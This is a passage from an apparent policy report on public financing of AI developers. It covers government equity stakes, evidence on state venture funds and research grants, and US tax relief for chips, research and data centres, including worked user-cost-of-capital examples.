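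Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute objects in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026) that the government's holdings other than Intel have returned little and that several had lost value by August. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because most venture funds would also look poor without their best investment. But nearly a third of the money went to Intel, and one success of that size is little evidence that officials can choose the next one.

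Lincicome's more serious point is that the government can influence the price of what it owns. He cites reports that officials pressed Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories while Apple was asking for tariff relief, and that Nvidia and SpaceX made their own deals with Intel under similar pressure. A Cato analysis estimates that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with the chip industry. Lincicome accepts that some of the difference comes from better management. But if some of it comes from customers who bought from Intel to please the White House, those customers paid for part of the taxpayers' profit. A venture capitalist's record is useful because outsiders decide what the shares are worth, but their valuation is a less informative test when the owner also sets tariffs.

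The government can benefit from a company's success without owning shares. The Biden administration required companies with CHIPS grants above $150 million to hand over part of any returns that exceeded their projections. Under that approach the government doesn't become an owner, but it gets paid only if the subsidised project does well, whereas shares pay if any part of the company does well. The Trump administration gave up profit-sharing with Intel in exchange for shares.

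### Legal authority

Much of the portfolio depends on generous readings of old laws. The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor bans share purchases. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment by Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required companies receiving grants to give the government shares or warrants. According to Lawfare, the Intel deal probably complies with the letter of the law but hardly with its spirit, because the government got shares in place of firm commitments to build factories. Intel warned investors that Congress, a court or a later administration could decide that all or part of the deal was unauthorised.

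A lawsuit over these deals is unlikely as long as the companies agree to them. Lawfare contrasts them with President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, which the owners fought and the Supreme Court struck down. Trump has said he worries that a stake in Nvidia could expose the government to charges of insider trading.

A cash purchase of shares in OpenAI would be harder to arrange than the Intel deal. Congress set aside the CHIPS money for semiconductors, and an administration can't spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated. Donated shares avoid that problem, which may partly explain why so much of the discussion is about gifts. Lawfare suggests that the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that can buy minority stakes, could arguably accept shares that a company hands over as part of a deal with another agency.

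### Price and exit

A government can't buy a stake until someone has valued it. Intel's shares had a market price, and the US government still got a discount of about 17%. A privately held developer has only the price of its last funding round. Estimates of OpenAI's value this autumn ranged from $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, so a 10% stake could have cost between $120 billion and $150 billion. That $30 billion difference is about as much as the US government has invested in all the companies in which it holds stakes. A state that wanted to help a developer could also overpay on purpose, and outsiders would struggle to tell that subsidy from an honest mistake.

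Selling the shares may be even harder. The Commerce Department could not sell its Intel shares for the first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to sell those it has received, but only through broad public offerings. Anthropic's $93.5 billion offering showed that the market can absorb large sales, but Lincicome expects private investors to abandon Intel if the government starts selling, because many bought the shares for their political backing. If so, part of the $41 billion depends on the government keeping its shares.

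Past American governments sold the stakes they took in companies. Washington received warrants when it rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 1980 and sold them at a profit three years later. It also sold its holdings from the 2008 financial crisis and the warrants it took from airlines during the pandemic. According to Lawfare, officials generally planned these stakes as temporary, and the 2008 programme had an end date in law. The current portfolio has no common end date and no rules on when to sell. Lincicome wants Congress to set terms for selling the stakes, while a pending defence bill would explicitly allow the Pentagon to buy more.

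Even a successful sale of the government's Intel shares wouldn't free the money for reinvestment, which is venture capital's fifth job. Federal agencies must normally pass what they earn to the Treasury, so the proceeds could not finance a young AI laboratory unless Congress voted to spend them that way.

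## Government venture funds and research grants

To invest repeatedly, a government needs either a fund that is allowed to keep its earnings or a budget that the legislature renews. Government venture funds buy shares in young companies, alone or beside private investors, and many can reinvest what they earn. Officials, or managers they hire, must choose among companies with short records and stop funding those that disappoint, whether they are buying shares or awarding research grants. The Intel deal and the Gulf funds involved little of either task.

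### Lerner and Mazzucato

Lerner (2009), in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams*, made the best-known case that governments do these jobs badly. He accepts that public money helped to build Silicon Valley, Singapore and Tel Aviv, but counts many failed programmes for every success. In an excerpt that Klein (2010) reproduces in *Josh Lerner on Public Policy Toward Entrepreneurship*, Lerner complains that decisions that seem sensible to officials can be far from what entrepreneurs and their backers need. He also worries that companies and officials steer the money towards themselves. He wants governments to guard against this and to connect local start-ups with foreign investors.

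Israel tried two ways of supporting venture funds in the early 1990s, and the second worked better. In 1992 its Inbal programme guaranteed investors in certain venture funds at least 70% of their initial money back, but the funds did poorly. The Yozma programme, which started in 1993, put about $8 million into each of ten private funds, up to 40% of a fund's capital. Private managers chose the companies and could buy out the state's share within five years at cost plus interest, which most did. Because a venture fund's returns depend on one or two big successes, Yozma's buyout option, which increased investors' gains, was more useful than Inbal's protection against losses.

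American states have repeated Inbal's mistake in a milder form by giving tax credits to angel investors, wealthy individuals who back start-ups. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell summarises her research on the credits, which raised the number of angel investments by about 18% but didn't appear to create additional high-tech companies or jobs. One investor explained, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss."

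Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* that the state takes risks at the earliest and most uncertain stage and that venture capitalists invest later. Her most famous example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and voice recognition, all of which public money helped to develop. Eesley adds biotechnology, mRNA vaccines and today's AI to the list. Mazzucato also complains that people judge governments by their failures and venture capitalists by their successes. This is a fair objection to Lerner's case histories, since most venture capital investments fail too.

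Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for a component is not the same as inventing the product. The American military, for example, did not plan the smartphone. The objection is fair, but it hardly weakens the case for public research, which is valuable partly because nobody has to know in advance who will use it.

Lerner and Mazzucato mostly write about different kinds of spending, so they disagree less than they seem to. The failures Lerner describes tend to be programmes that choose companies or try to create a venture industry, while many of the successes Mazzucato describes are research programmes and government purchases. Recent evidence supports Mazzucato on research. *Venture Capital Response to Government Funded Basic Science* examines the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to map the human brain. Afterwards,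 neurotechnology start-ups became more likely to raise venture capital, raised it at higher valuations and had more successful exits, partly because the supply of trained researchers had grown.

Private money doesn't seem to replace federal research funding well. Howell and her colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities and found that a sharp fall in federal funding nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up. It also doubled the chance of appearing as an inventor on a patent, apparently because the companies that stepped in wanted to own the results. This evidence doesn't show whether officials can choose between two AI developers.

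### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state companies in socialist economies could lose money for years because they expected the government to cover the losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. A company with a hard budget constraint has to close when its money runs out.

The problem can arise even when the funder is sensible. Suppose a government puts $100 million into a developer and the results are disappointing, but another $60 million would finish a model worth $80 million. The project would not have been worth starting at a total cost of $160 million, but the first $100 million is already spent, so spending another $60 million now makes sense. Founders can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe a threat to stop funding, and those with weak projects have good reason to apply. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin formalized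 this argument in 1995.

Private investors face the same temptation, but a venture fund usually needs an outside investor to join the next round. That investor has no earlier investment to rescue, so it is free to decline.

Politics makes it even harder for a government to stop funding a project. If the finished model in the example were worth only $40 million, a private investor would refuse to spend $60 million on it. A minister who would also pay $30 million to avoid job losses and bad publicity might continue, because the combined benefit of $70 million exceeds the cost.

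A binding promise to fund every round would protect a developer from the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, but it would also give the developer less reason to control its spending. A government could instead set the tests for further funding in advance and let outsiders judge the results, or it could pay only when a private investor joins each round on the same terms. The second rule is easier to enforce, but it offers much less protection because private investors will refuse to invest in a bad market.

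### What China's funds chose

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,863 Chinese government venture funds, which invested $912 billion across all industries in the decade to mid-2023. AI companies received $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million for each of the 9,623 companies. The paper defines AI companies broadly, including any firm whose registered business mentions terms such as big data, robotics or automation.

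Most of the money passes through other funds before it reaches a company, so the researchers traced ownership down four levels, which linked over 90% of the money to firms that make something. They then compared these firms with firms backed by private funds, counting the software each had produced before and after the investment.

At the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as the average state-backed one. By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms had increased their output by around 500%, faster than the privately backed firms, which still produced more in total. A high growth rate is easier to reach from a low starting point. For example, a firm that goes from two programs to 12 has grown by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 has grown by 400% but added more than twice as many programs.

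The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply wasted the money or gave it to friends, but they are weaker evidence that officials choose well. The number of programs is a poor measure of their value. Chinese public bodies also buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year, and a city that owns part of a company may be inclined to order from it. Those orders would raise the company's output even if the original investment was a poor choice.

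Government funds also invested where private funds were scarce. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread across the country and are somewhat over-represented in poorer regions, relative to the number of AI firms there. Firms with a backer from their own region later produced more than firms with a distant backer, although the two groups had looked alike beforehand. Local knowledge is a plausible explanation, because the same was true of private funds, but local favours could also explain the result for government funds.

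Of the AI firms with government backing, 4,115 also raised private money, and the government invested first in about 71% of them. This share alone is weak evidence that government money attracts private investment (crowding in), because it leaves out every firm where the state invested and nobody followed. Among all the firms that the state backed first, private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly than when its money had come through another fund. The difference was larger for firms with little software to show.

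How government money reaches a firm matters because private investors seem to treat an official's direct choice as information. They could be inferring that the firm is good or that the government will treat it favorably. Beraja and colleagues allow for both and warn against drawing general lessons from China, where so much depends on official policy. They also say that it remains to be shown whether the returns justified the investment, even there. Their comparison covers which firms the funds chose but not how quickly the funds gave up on bad ones.

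### Do good managers want the state's money?

A government can choose only among those willing to take its money. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested this willingness in China in 2019. They studied managers of venture and private equity funds, rather than start-ups, to see how attractive they found the state as a limited partner.

The experiment ran through Zero2IPO, a company that serves the Chinese venture industry. Managers at 688 firms, which together handled nearly $1 trillion, each rated 20 invented investors on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers varied the profiles at random, so investors with government ties were otherwise the same, on average, as those without. The managers knew the profiles were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO would use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

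Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, from an average of about 6.4. This effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in ratings, which was about two points, but the amount of money an investor could offer also had little effect on ratings. By comparing the two effects, the researchers estimate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid a backer with government ties.

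The best-performing private managers minded having a state partner most, while managers of funds that the state already partly owned didn't mind. This is worrying because if the best managers can refuse, the government has to choose from those who are left. Central government agencies put managers off more than local governments did, perhaps because a local government can help with permits and taxes. Chicago Booth lists faster approval, better information and useful connections among the benefits that managers see in a state partner. The managers' main complaint was interference in investment decisions.

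In a parallel survey, by contrast, 311 investors rated hypothetical fund managers about 0.65 points higher when the managers already had government money. This fits the finding that private funds in China follow the state's direct investments. Government money can reassure other investors while putting off the managers they would most like to hire.

### Mixed backing and crowding out

Outside China, the evidence favours combining public money with private money. In *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015), Brander, Du and Hellmann found that companies with both government and private backers raised more than companies with only private backers, and much more than those with only government backers. Companies with both were also more likely to list on a stock market or find a buyer, largely because they had more money. Countries and periods with more government venture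 capital had more venture-backed companies overall, which suggests that public money mostly added to private money.

An earlier version of the study covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008, according to NBER's summary of *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2011). Companies that got a modest share of their money from government tended to have better results, and those that got a large share tended to have worse ones. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010) report that the better results appeared only where the government supported a venture firm without owning it, and that the worse results appeared mainly when private capital was abundant.

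*The Performance of Publicly Managed Venture Capital*, from the Dutch government's economic research bureau, reaches a similar conclusion. When a publicly managed fund took part, a company's chance of an exit was 5.1 percentage points lower than with purely private backing. Results seem to depend on who makes the decisions as well as who supplies the money. For frontier AI, the warning about abundant private capital matters more, because a government that joined a record $65 billion round would be investing under the conditions associated with poor results in the earlier data.

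Public money can even reduce companies' total funding. Canada gave tax credits to individuals who invested in venture funds sponsored by labour unions. In *Crowding out private equity*, Cumming and MacIntosh (2006) studied the years from 1977 to 2001 and concluded that these funds had displaced so much other investment that Canada's total venture capital shrank.

In a hypothetical example, private investors plan to put $100 million into start-ups and expect to earn 15% a year. Subsidised funds then add $40 million. Savers in these funds get a tax credit, so they accept lower returns, and the funds can pay more for shares. The higher prices reduce everyone's expected return to 8%, and private investors withdraw $60 million. Start-ups now get $80 million instead of $100 million, even though taxpayers have paid for the credit.

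A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2016) reports very similar results with data up to 2011. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, also found signs of crowding out in Canada, though they call their evidence suggestive. Investment Executive reported that an industry association objected, citing a study showing that the union-sponsored funds had outperformed institutional venture funds over ten years. The association had an obvious interest in the matter, and a fund can earn good returns for its savers while still crowding out other investors.

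The Canadian and international results can both be true. The Canadian subsidy went to funds that competed with private ones for the same deals, while the companies that did best in the international data had both government and private backers. A state fund that outbids private investors for shares in OpenAI would be closer to the Canadian case.

### American research grants

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives the clearest evidence on selection, because its officials rank the applicants. A company can win about $150,000 to test an idea (Phase 1) and, some months later, apply for about $1 million to develop it (Phase 2).

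The early studies disagreed. Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared grant winners with similar companies over ten years and found that the winners grew faster and attracted more venture capital. The advantage was limited to regions that already had a lot of venture investment, and winning several grants didn't increase it. A later study by Scott Wallsten, which Howell described in a presentation to the National Academies, compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants. He found no measurable effect on employment and concluded that the grants had displaced the companies' own research spending. Both results are hard to interpret because the winners may have been better companies to begin with, or better at writing applications.

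Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, estimated the effect of grants by comparing companies that won and lost Department of Energy grant competitions. Officials ranked the companies before they knew how many grants the budget would cover, so the lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser in a competition should be much alike. If these winners then do better as a group than these losers, the grant is the likely reason.

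A Phase 1 grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue, and helped most where companies were short of money. Howell thinks the grant helped by paying for a prototype, which let investors see for themselves whether it worked, and not by acting as a seal of approval. Direct state investment in China does seem to act as one.

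Phase 2 provided nearly seven times as much money as Phase 1, but its only measurable effect was a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and many of them had found venture capital in the meantime. The rules also discouraged companies that had changed their plans or sold more than half their shares to investors. This left the government with a weaker group of applicants for its larger grants, much as it would be left with weaker managers if China's best ones turned it down.

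Larger companies that won many awards seemed to use them in place of private money, in both the energy programme and a similar one at the US Air Force. It looks as if the agencies kept paying familiar applicants, a mild form of the soft budget constraint. Howell and her colleagues found a partial remedy at the Air Force. In 2018 it added open competitions, which let companies propose things that officials hadn't thought of, to its conventional ones, which specified in detail what it wanted. Winning an open competition raised a company's chances of selling its technology to the military and of attracting venture capital, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. The open competitions also attracted more newcomers.

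### From $150,000 to $65 billion

Anthropic's largest private round could have paid for more than 430,000 Phase 1 grants. Even the average Chinese AI firm in the data received only $19 million from the state, less than Anthropic spent on compute per day in the first half of 2026. None of these studies includes a government investment as large as a frontier AI company needs, and there are several reasons to doubt that the good results would hold at that scale.

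The grants Howell studied worked because they paid for tests that poor companies couldn't afford. A developer that can raise billions has already tested its technology many times, and its investors can read its accounts and try its models. They would learn little about the technology from an official's approval, although they might learn something about the developer's chances of getting government contracts or a rescue.

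Small grants also allow a government to be wrong often. If it backs 1,000 companies and 900 fail, the other 100 may justify the programme. A country that puts everything into one developer has no other investments to offset a failure, and it won't learn much about its own judgement because it has no other companies to compare with the one it chose. Ending support is also harder, because more people will lobby for a national champion with thousands of employees and years of unpaid compute contracts than for a company that has lost a $150,000 grant.

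The case for small grants to new AI laboratories is better, but training costs limit it. A laboratory could use a few million dollars to show that a new training method works on a small model. The full-sized model might then cost hundreds of millions, and the small result may not hold at that size, so investors would still take a large risk. The grant would at least give them some evidence before they commit larger sums, which is the purpose of funding in stages.

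### State-backed developers in 2026

China's national AI fund, which dates from January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The national venture fund launched in December 2025 is much larger, at $138 billion, but most of that is money the government hopes to attract from local governments and private investors over 20 years. Officials said at the launch that the fund would concentrate on young companies and invest no more than 50 million yuan (about $7 million) in any one of them. That limit is sensible for early-stage investing but far too low for a frontier AI developer's funding round.

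The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* acknowledges the corruption and waste in the state semiconductor funds that preceded the AI fund, but argues that critics overlook a recent shift in Chinese policy to what it calls "platform state capitalism". The shift may be real, but it is too recent to have much of a track record.

Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai has the clearest state backing. The company, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in a total of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million), less than the roughly 2.2 billion yuan Z.ai had spent on research in 2024. It also had private backers, including Alibaba and Tencent, and raised over $500 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

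State money played a much smaller part in starting DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used his hedge fund, High-Flyer, to finance the models that made the company famous in early 2025. Moonshot relied mainly on technology companies and private venture funds in its first years, and Alibaba alone paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Any later state investment can't have produced those early results.

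European governments have invested less. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined Mistral's €105 million first round in June 2023, when the company was a few weeks old. An American venture firm led the round, so Mistral had the kind of mixed public and private backing that did well in the international data. Bpifrance also took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion round in 2025, but the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of that, so all the other investors together supplied at most €400 million. Bpifrance may have mattered more in 2023, when investors had less evidence about the company, though Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta and would probably have found investors anyway.

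Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and help them in other ways, including with access to public compute. Its chair, James Wise, is a venture capitalist, which may help it choose companies to back. But its budget would have covered only about three weeks of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026. That is enough to back specialised or very young companies, but not to pay for a competitor to Claude.

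South Korea's National Growth Fund is much larger, at 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) over five years, half of it from private sources. The government's original plan set aside about 30 trillion won for AI. The plan put only about a third of the whole fund into shares, bought directly or through other funds, and the rest into loans and infrastructure. The money for shares also has to cover chip makers, battery companies and other industries. Even so, South Korea could afford a few large investments in AI developers if it concentrated its money.

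The models from these countries are good but not the best. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 58 points in late September 2026. In a comparison Xiaomi published that month, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44. VentureBeat put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, one of the company's smaller models, at 39. Xiaomi's own MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, the highest of any model with downloadable weights, so Mistral's downloadable models also ranked below it.

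These scores are very weak evidence about whether state investment works. Xiaomi is a listed company that can pay for AI out of its phone and car businesses, and its model did slightly better than that of Z.ai, the developer with the clearest state backing. DeepSeek became famous with private funding. All of these developers save money by following the leaders, whoever their shareholders are. The gap to Anthropic doesn't prove that state investment fails, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

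The state may have contributed more through universities than through its shareholdings. Z.ai was spun out of a public university, and Liang studied at another, Zhejiang University. That would support Mazzucato's argument more than it supports the case for a government venture fund.

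## Tax relief for research, chips and data centres

With tax relief, officials don't have to choose companies. The legislature sets the conditions, and any company that meets them can claim the relief until the law expires or the legislature repeals it. The cost can grow enormously because nobody has to approve it each year. When Virginia first exempted data centre equipment from its sales tax, lawmakers expected to lose about $2.1 million a year. By 2025 the annual loss had reached an estimated $1.9 billion, about 900 times as much, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group that wants the state to spend the money on public services instead.

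Tax relief that lasts for years suits companies because data centres take a long time to plan and build. However, companies still have to find the money before they receive the relief.

### What a deduction is worth

Economists measure how taxes affect investment with the user cost of capital. This is the amount a machine must earn in a year, before tax, to be worth buying. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) compares it to the rent a company would have to pay for the machine. The standard formula is:

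c = p(r + δ)(1 − k − τz)/(1 − τ)

Here c is the user cost, p is the machine's price, r is the after-tax return that investors require each year, and δ is the share of its value that the machine loses each year. The tax terms are k, the investment credit as a share of the price; τ, the tax rate on profits; and z, the value today of all the tax deductions the company will get for each dollar of the price. Unlike a credit, a deduction only reduces taxable profit, so a dollar of deductions saves τ dollars of tax.

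The credit and the deductions together reduce the machine's cost to p(1 − k − τz). Each year the machine has to earn r + δ on that amount to pay investors and cover its loss of value. The government takes a share τ of the earnings, so dividing the required earnings by 1 − τ gives what the machine must earn before tax.

Suppose a profitable cloud company buys $1 billion of servers, pays tax at 21% and has investors who want an 8% annual return. A dollar of tax saved a year from now is then worth about 93 cents today. Under the normal American schedule, the company deducts the price of the servers over five years, starting halfway through the first, so the deductions run into a sixth tax year. Expensing lets it deduct the whole price at once.

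| Tax year | Tax saved, normal schedule | Value today | Tax saved, expensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42.0 million | $42.0 million | $210 million |
| 2 | $67.2 million | $62.2 million | – |
| 3 | $40.3 million | $34.6 million | – |
| 4 | $24.2 million | $19.2 million | – |
| 5 | $24.2 million | $17.8 million | – |
| 6 | $12.1 million | $8.2 million | – |
| Total | $210 million | $184 million | $210 million |

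Expensing saves the company an extra $168 million in tax in the first year, but the company pays all of it back over the next five years, when it has no deductions left for these servers. Having the money early is worth $26 million to the company, or 2.6% of the price. In the formula, z rises from 0.876 to 1. If the servers lose a quarter of their value each year, the user cost falls from $341 million to $330 million, or about 3%.

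A 35% investment credit is worth much more than expensing, because the company never gives it back. On $1 billion of equipment, the credit is $350 million. American law makes the company subtract the credit from the cost it deducts, so with expensing it deducts $650 million instead of $1 billion and loses $73.5 million of tax savings. That leaves a net benefit of $276.5 million, more than ten times the value of expensing. The user cost formula has to reflect the smaller deduction, with τz(1 − k) in place of τz. The user cost then falls by exactly 35%, to $214.5 million. Uncorrected, the formula would give a fall of 44%.

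### The 2025 tax law

Congress had been phasing out the immediate deduction for equipment, which was due to fall from 40% of the cost in 2025 to 20% in 2026 and zero in 2027. The tax law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently restored it to 100%. Servers, networking gear and cooling equipment qualify, but the owner of a data centre must still deduct the cost of its shell over 39 years.

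Factory buildings, including chip factories, do qualify for expensing if construction begins by the end of 2028. Brosy notes in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* that the United States had never allowed this and that most countries don't. He cites official estimates that, over ten years, expensing will cost $363 billion for equipment, $141 billion for factory buildings and $141 billion for research. Those figures cover all industries, and part of the cost is only a delay in tax payments.

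The research rule matters most to AI developers, because the salaries and rented compute that go into a new model are largely research spending. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research over five years. A developer with no past losses that took in $5 billion and spent it all on domestic research could deduct at most $1 billion in the first year. It would have owed at least $840 million in tax on at least $4 billion of taxable income, despite making no profit. The 2025 law again lets companies deduct domestic research at once, so the same developer would owe nothing. The change removes a serious obstacle for companies near break-even, but it doesn't pay for any research.

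Large technology companies benefited immediately. In *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) calculate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together saved $15.3 billion in 2025 by deducting equipment faster than it wears out. They saved another $13.8 billion by deducting research costs from earlier years that the old rule had made them spread out. Wamhoff and Gardner, who work for a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks, point out that a deduction for past research can't encourage anyone to do it. The equipment deduction has the same problem to a lesser extent, because it also covers equipment that companies had bought before the law passed. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) cites an official estimate of $16 billion in 2025 for those earlier purchases.

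Very large companies face a minimum tax of 15% on the profits they report to shareholders, which may cancel some of their research savings. Meta said the tax would reduce its benefit from the 2025 law by about $16 billion, although the Treasury has since proposed a rule that could restore most of that. The tax hardly affects the savings on equipment, because Congress made an exception for accelerated deductions.

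ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) reports that federal tax breaks of all kinds saved Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta $68.2 billion in 2025. That is more than twice what the US government has put into its entire share portfolio. The comparison overstates tax relief as a source of AI funding, because the total includes breaks for executives' stock options and tax that is only deferred. Still, it shows how much larger a subsidy can become when the government doesn't have to negotiate it with each company.

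### Why a company with losses gets less

Suppose a developer that will have no taxable profit until the sixth year buys the $1 billion of servers. With expensing, it carries the whole deduction forward and saves $210 million in that year. Without expensing, it carries forward the deductions from the first five years, takes the last one in the sixth, and saves the same $210 million that year, so expensing gives it no benefit. The saving is worth only $143 million today, compared with $210 million for the cloud company that can use it at once. The result is slightly worse still for the developer because past losses can cancel at most 80% of a company's taxable income in any one year.

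Most developers also rent much of their compute, and the owner of the servers claims the deduction. Competition might force a cloud company to pass on its gain through lower rent, but the company has little reason to when customers are short of capacity, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026. Even if it passed on the whole gain, a saving of about 3% wouldn't decide whether a new laboratory could afford to train a frontier model.

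A government could help companies with losses by making a credit refundable, which means the treasury pays cash for any part that exceeds the company's tax bill. A transferable credit can have a similar effect, because the company sells it to another taxpayer that owes tax. An ordinary $350 million credit is worth $238 million today to a developer that has no tax bill and must wait five years to use it. A refundable credit would bring the developer the full $350 million. If the developer could sell a transferable credit at 93 cents on the dollar, it would get $325.5 million and the buyer would gain $24.5 million.

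Refundable and transferable credits would make tax relief more like a grant, but the developer would still need other money for the remaining 65% of the price. Unlike a venture fund, the government would have no right to withhold the next payment if the developer's model performed worse than expected.

### The chip-factory credit

The United States already has a refundable credit of this size for companies that build factories for chips or chipmaking machines. The CHIPS Act set it at 25% in 2022, and the 2025 law raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025, as Thomson Reuters explains. Companies can take the credit as a payment, so they benefit even if they owe no tax.

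The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* found that Intel had reported $9.9 billion of these credits, two-thirds of the total disclosed by listed companies. The government received its Intel shares in return for $8.9 billion of CHIPS Act and defence money, but it received none for the credits, which were worth more.

Like Virginia's exemption, the chip credit has outgrown its original estimate. Congress expected it to cost $24.3 billion over its first ten years. Official estimates now imply more than $70 billion, even if the credit expires on schedule. Cato thinks an outside estimate of $205.6 billion is probably too high. The CHIPS Act's grants and loans, by contrast, had a fixed budget of $39 billion.

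China has relied more on state shareholding. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has about $47.5 billion. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, stresses that this is more than the American grant budget, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). But by official estimates, the American tax credit alone will cost more than the fund. The Chinese fund may get some of its money back by selling its shares. It can also choose which companies to support, while the American credit goes to every factory that qualifies.

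To receive the credit, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026. It can do so by starting significant physical work or by spending at least 5% of the final cost, according to Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*. Design work, permits and clearing the site don't count. If construction starts in time, a factory can open up to ten years later and still qualify, so the Treasury will be paying for the credit well into the 2030s even if Congress doesn't extend the deadline.

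Congress may well extend it. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's tax committee, Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, support an extension, and on 19 November Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to extend it by five years. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) suggests that lawmakers could attach an extension to the government funding bill that must pass by 11 December. But Democrats might prefer to wait until they control Congress in January.

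In a letter to the White House science office dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked for the same credit to cover AI data centres, AI server production, and electrical equipment such as transformers. He argued that this would lower the cost of capital and bring in private money. Business Day (2025) reported that Sam Altman repeated the request publicly the following week, saying that rebuilding American industry "across the entire stack" would help everyone in the business. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee complained that OpenAI wanted to repurpose a credit that Congress had created to bring chip production back to the United States.

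If all $500 billion of OpenAI's Stargate programme qualified at 35%, the credit would come to $175 billion, almost half of what officials expect expensing for all American businesses to cost over ten years. OpenAI would benefit more than a developer that only rents, because it buys many of its own chips and servers. It could also use the credit despite its losses, if the credit could still be taken as cash. A year later, Congress hasn't extended the credit to data centres. Wyden, one of the credit's main supporters, has proposed denying data centres expensing and adding a new tax on their operators.

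### Do companies invest more?

The best-known study of expensing, Zwick and Mahon's *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), used data on more than 120,000 American firms from two periods when Congress temporarily let companies deduct part of the cost of equipment immediately. Investment in eligible equipment rose by 10.4% relative to other investment between 2001 and 2004, and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded 95% more strongly than big ones.

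Firms responded when the deduction produced cash immediately, but not when the benefit came only in later years. The Tax Foundation, which favours expensing, explains that this held even though firms with losses could use the deduction later. Loss-making developers are therefore unlikely to respond, but young, profitable companies are likely to respond strongly if they have trouble raising money.

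Amazon and Microsoft don't look much like the firms that responded most, because they are large and can borrow easily. They also buy servers that last only a few years, and Chicago Booth's *Small and Cash-Poor Companies Respond More to Tax Breaks for New Equipment* reports a stronger response from firms that bought long-lived equipment. The corporate tax rate was 35% in the years Zwick and Mahon studied, so an early deduction was worth more then than it is now at 21%.

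The Congressional Research Service expects a much smaller effect across the economy. It assumes that a 1% fall in user cost raises investment by 0.6%, a midpoint from earlier studies, and estimates that the expensing rules in the 2025 law will increase business investment by 1.3%. Brosy reports a similar estimate of 1.5% for those rules combined with looser limits on interest deductions. Some recent research finds much stronger responses, but the Congressional Research Service thinks errors in measuring the user cost may have inflated those estimates.

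With an elasticity of 0.6, the 3% fall in user cost in the server example would raise spending on servers by about 2%. The four largest data centre builders planned to increase their capital spending by 77% in 2026. Expensing can explain very little of that increase, even if they respond more strongly than the average firm. They must be spending more mainly because they expect demand for AI to grow and fear being left behind.

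Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate the cost of expensing for AI data centres by examining a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would end it for most of them. Their central estimate is that the bill would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036. It would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose a little money each year from 2034, because companies would still be claiming deductions they could otherwise have used earlier. The estimate depends on guesses about how many data centres would count as AI data centres and how many would qualify for the bill's exemption for green buildings. Other plausible guesses give totals from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion.

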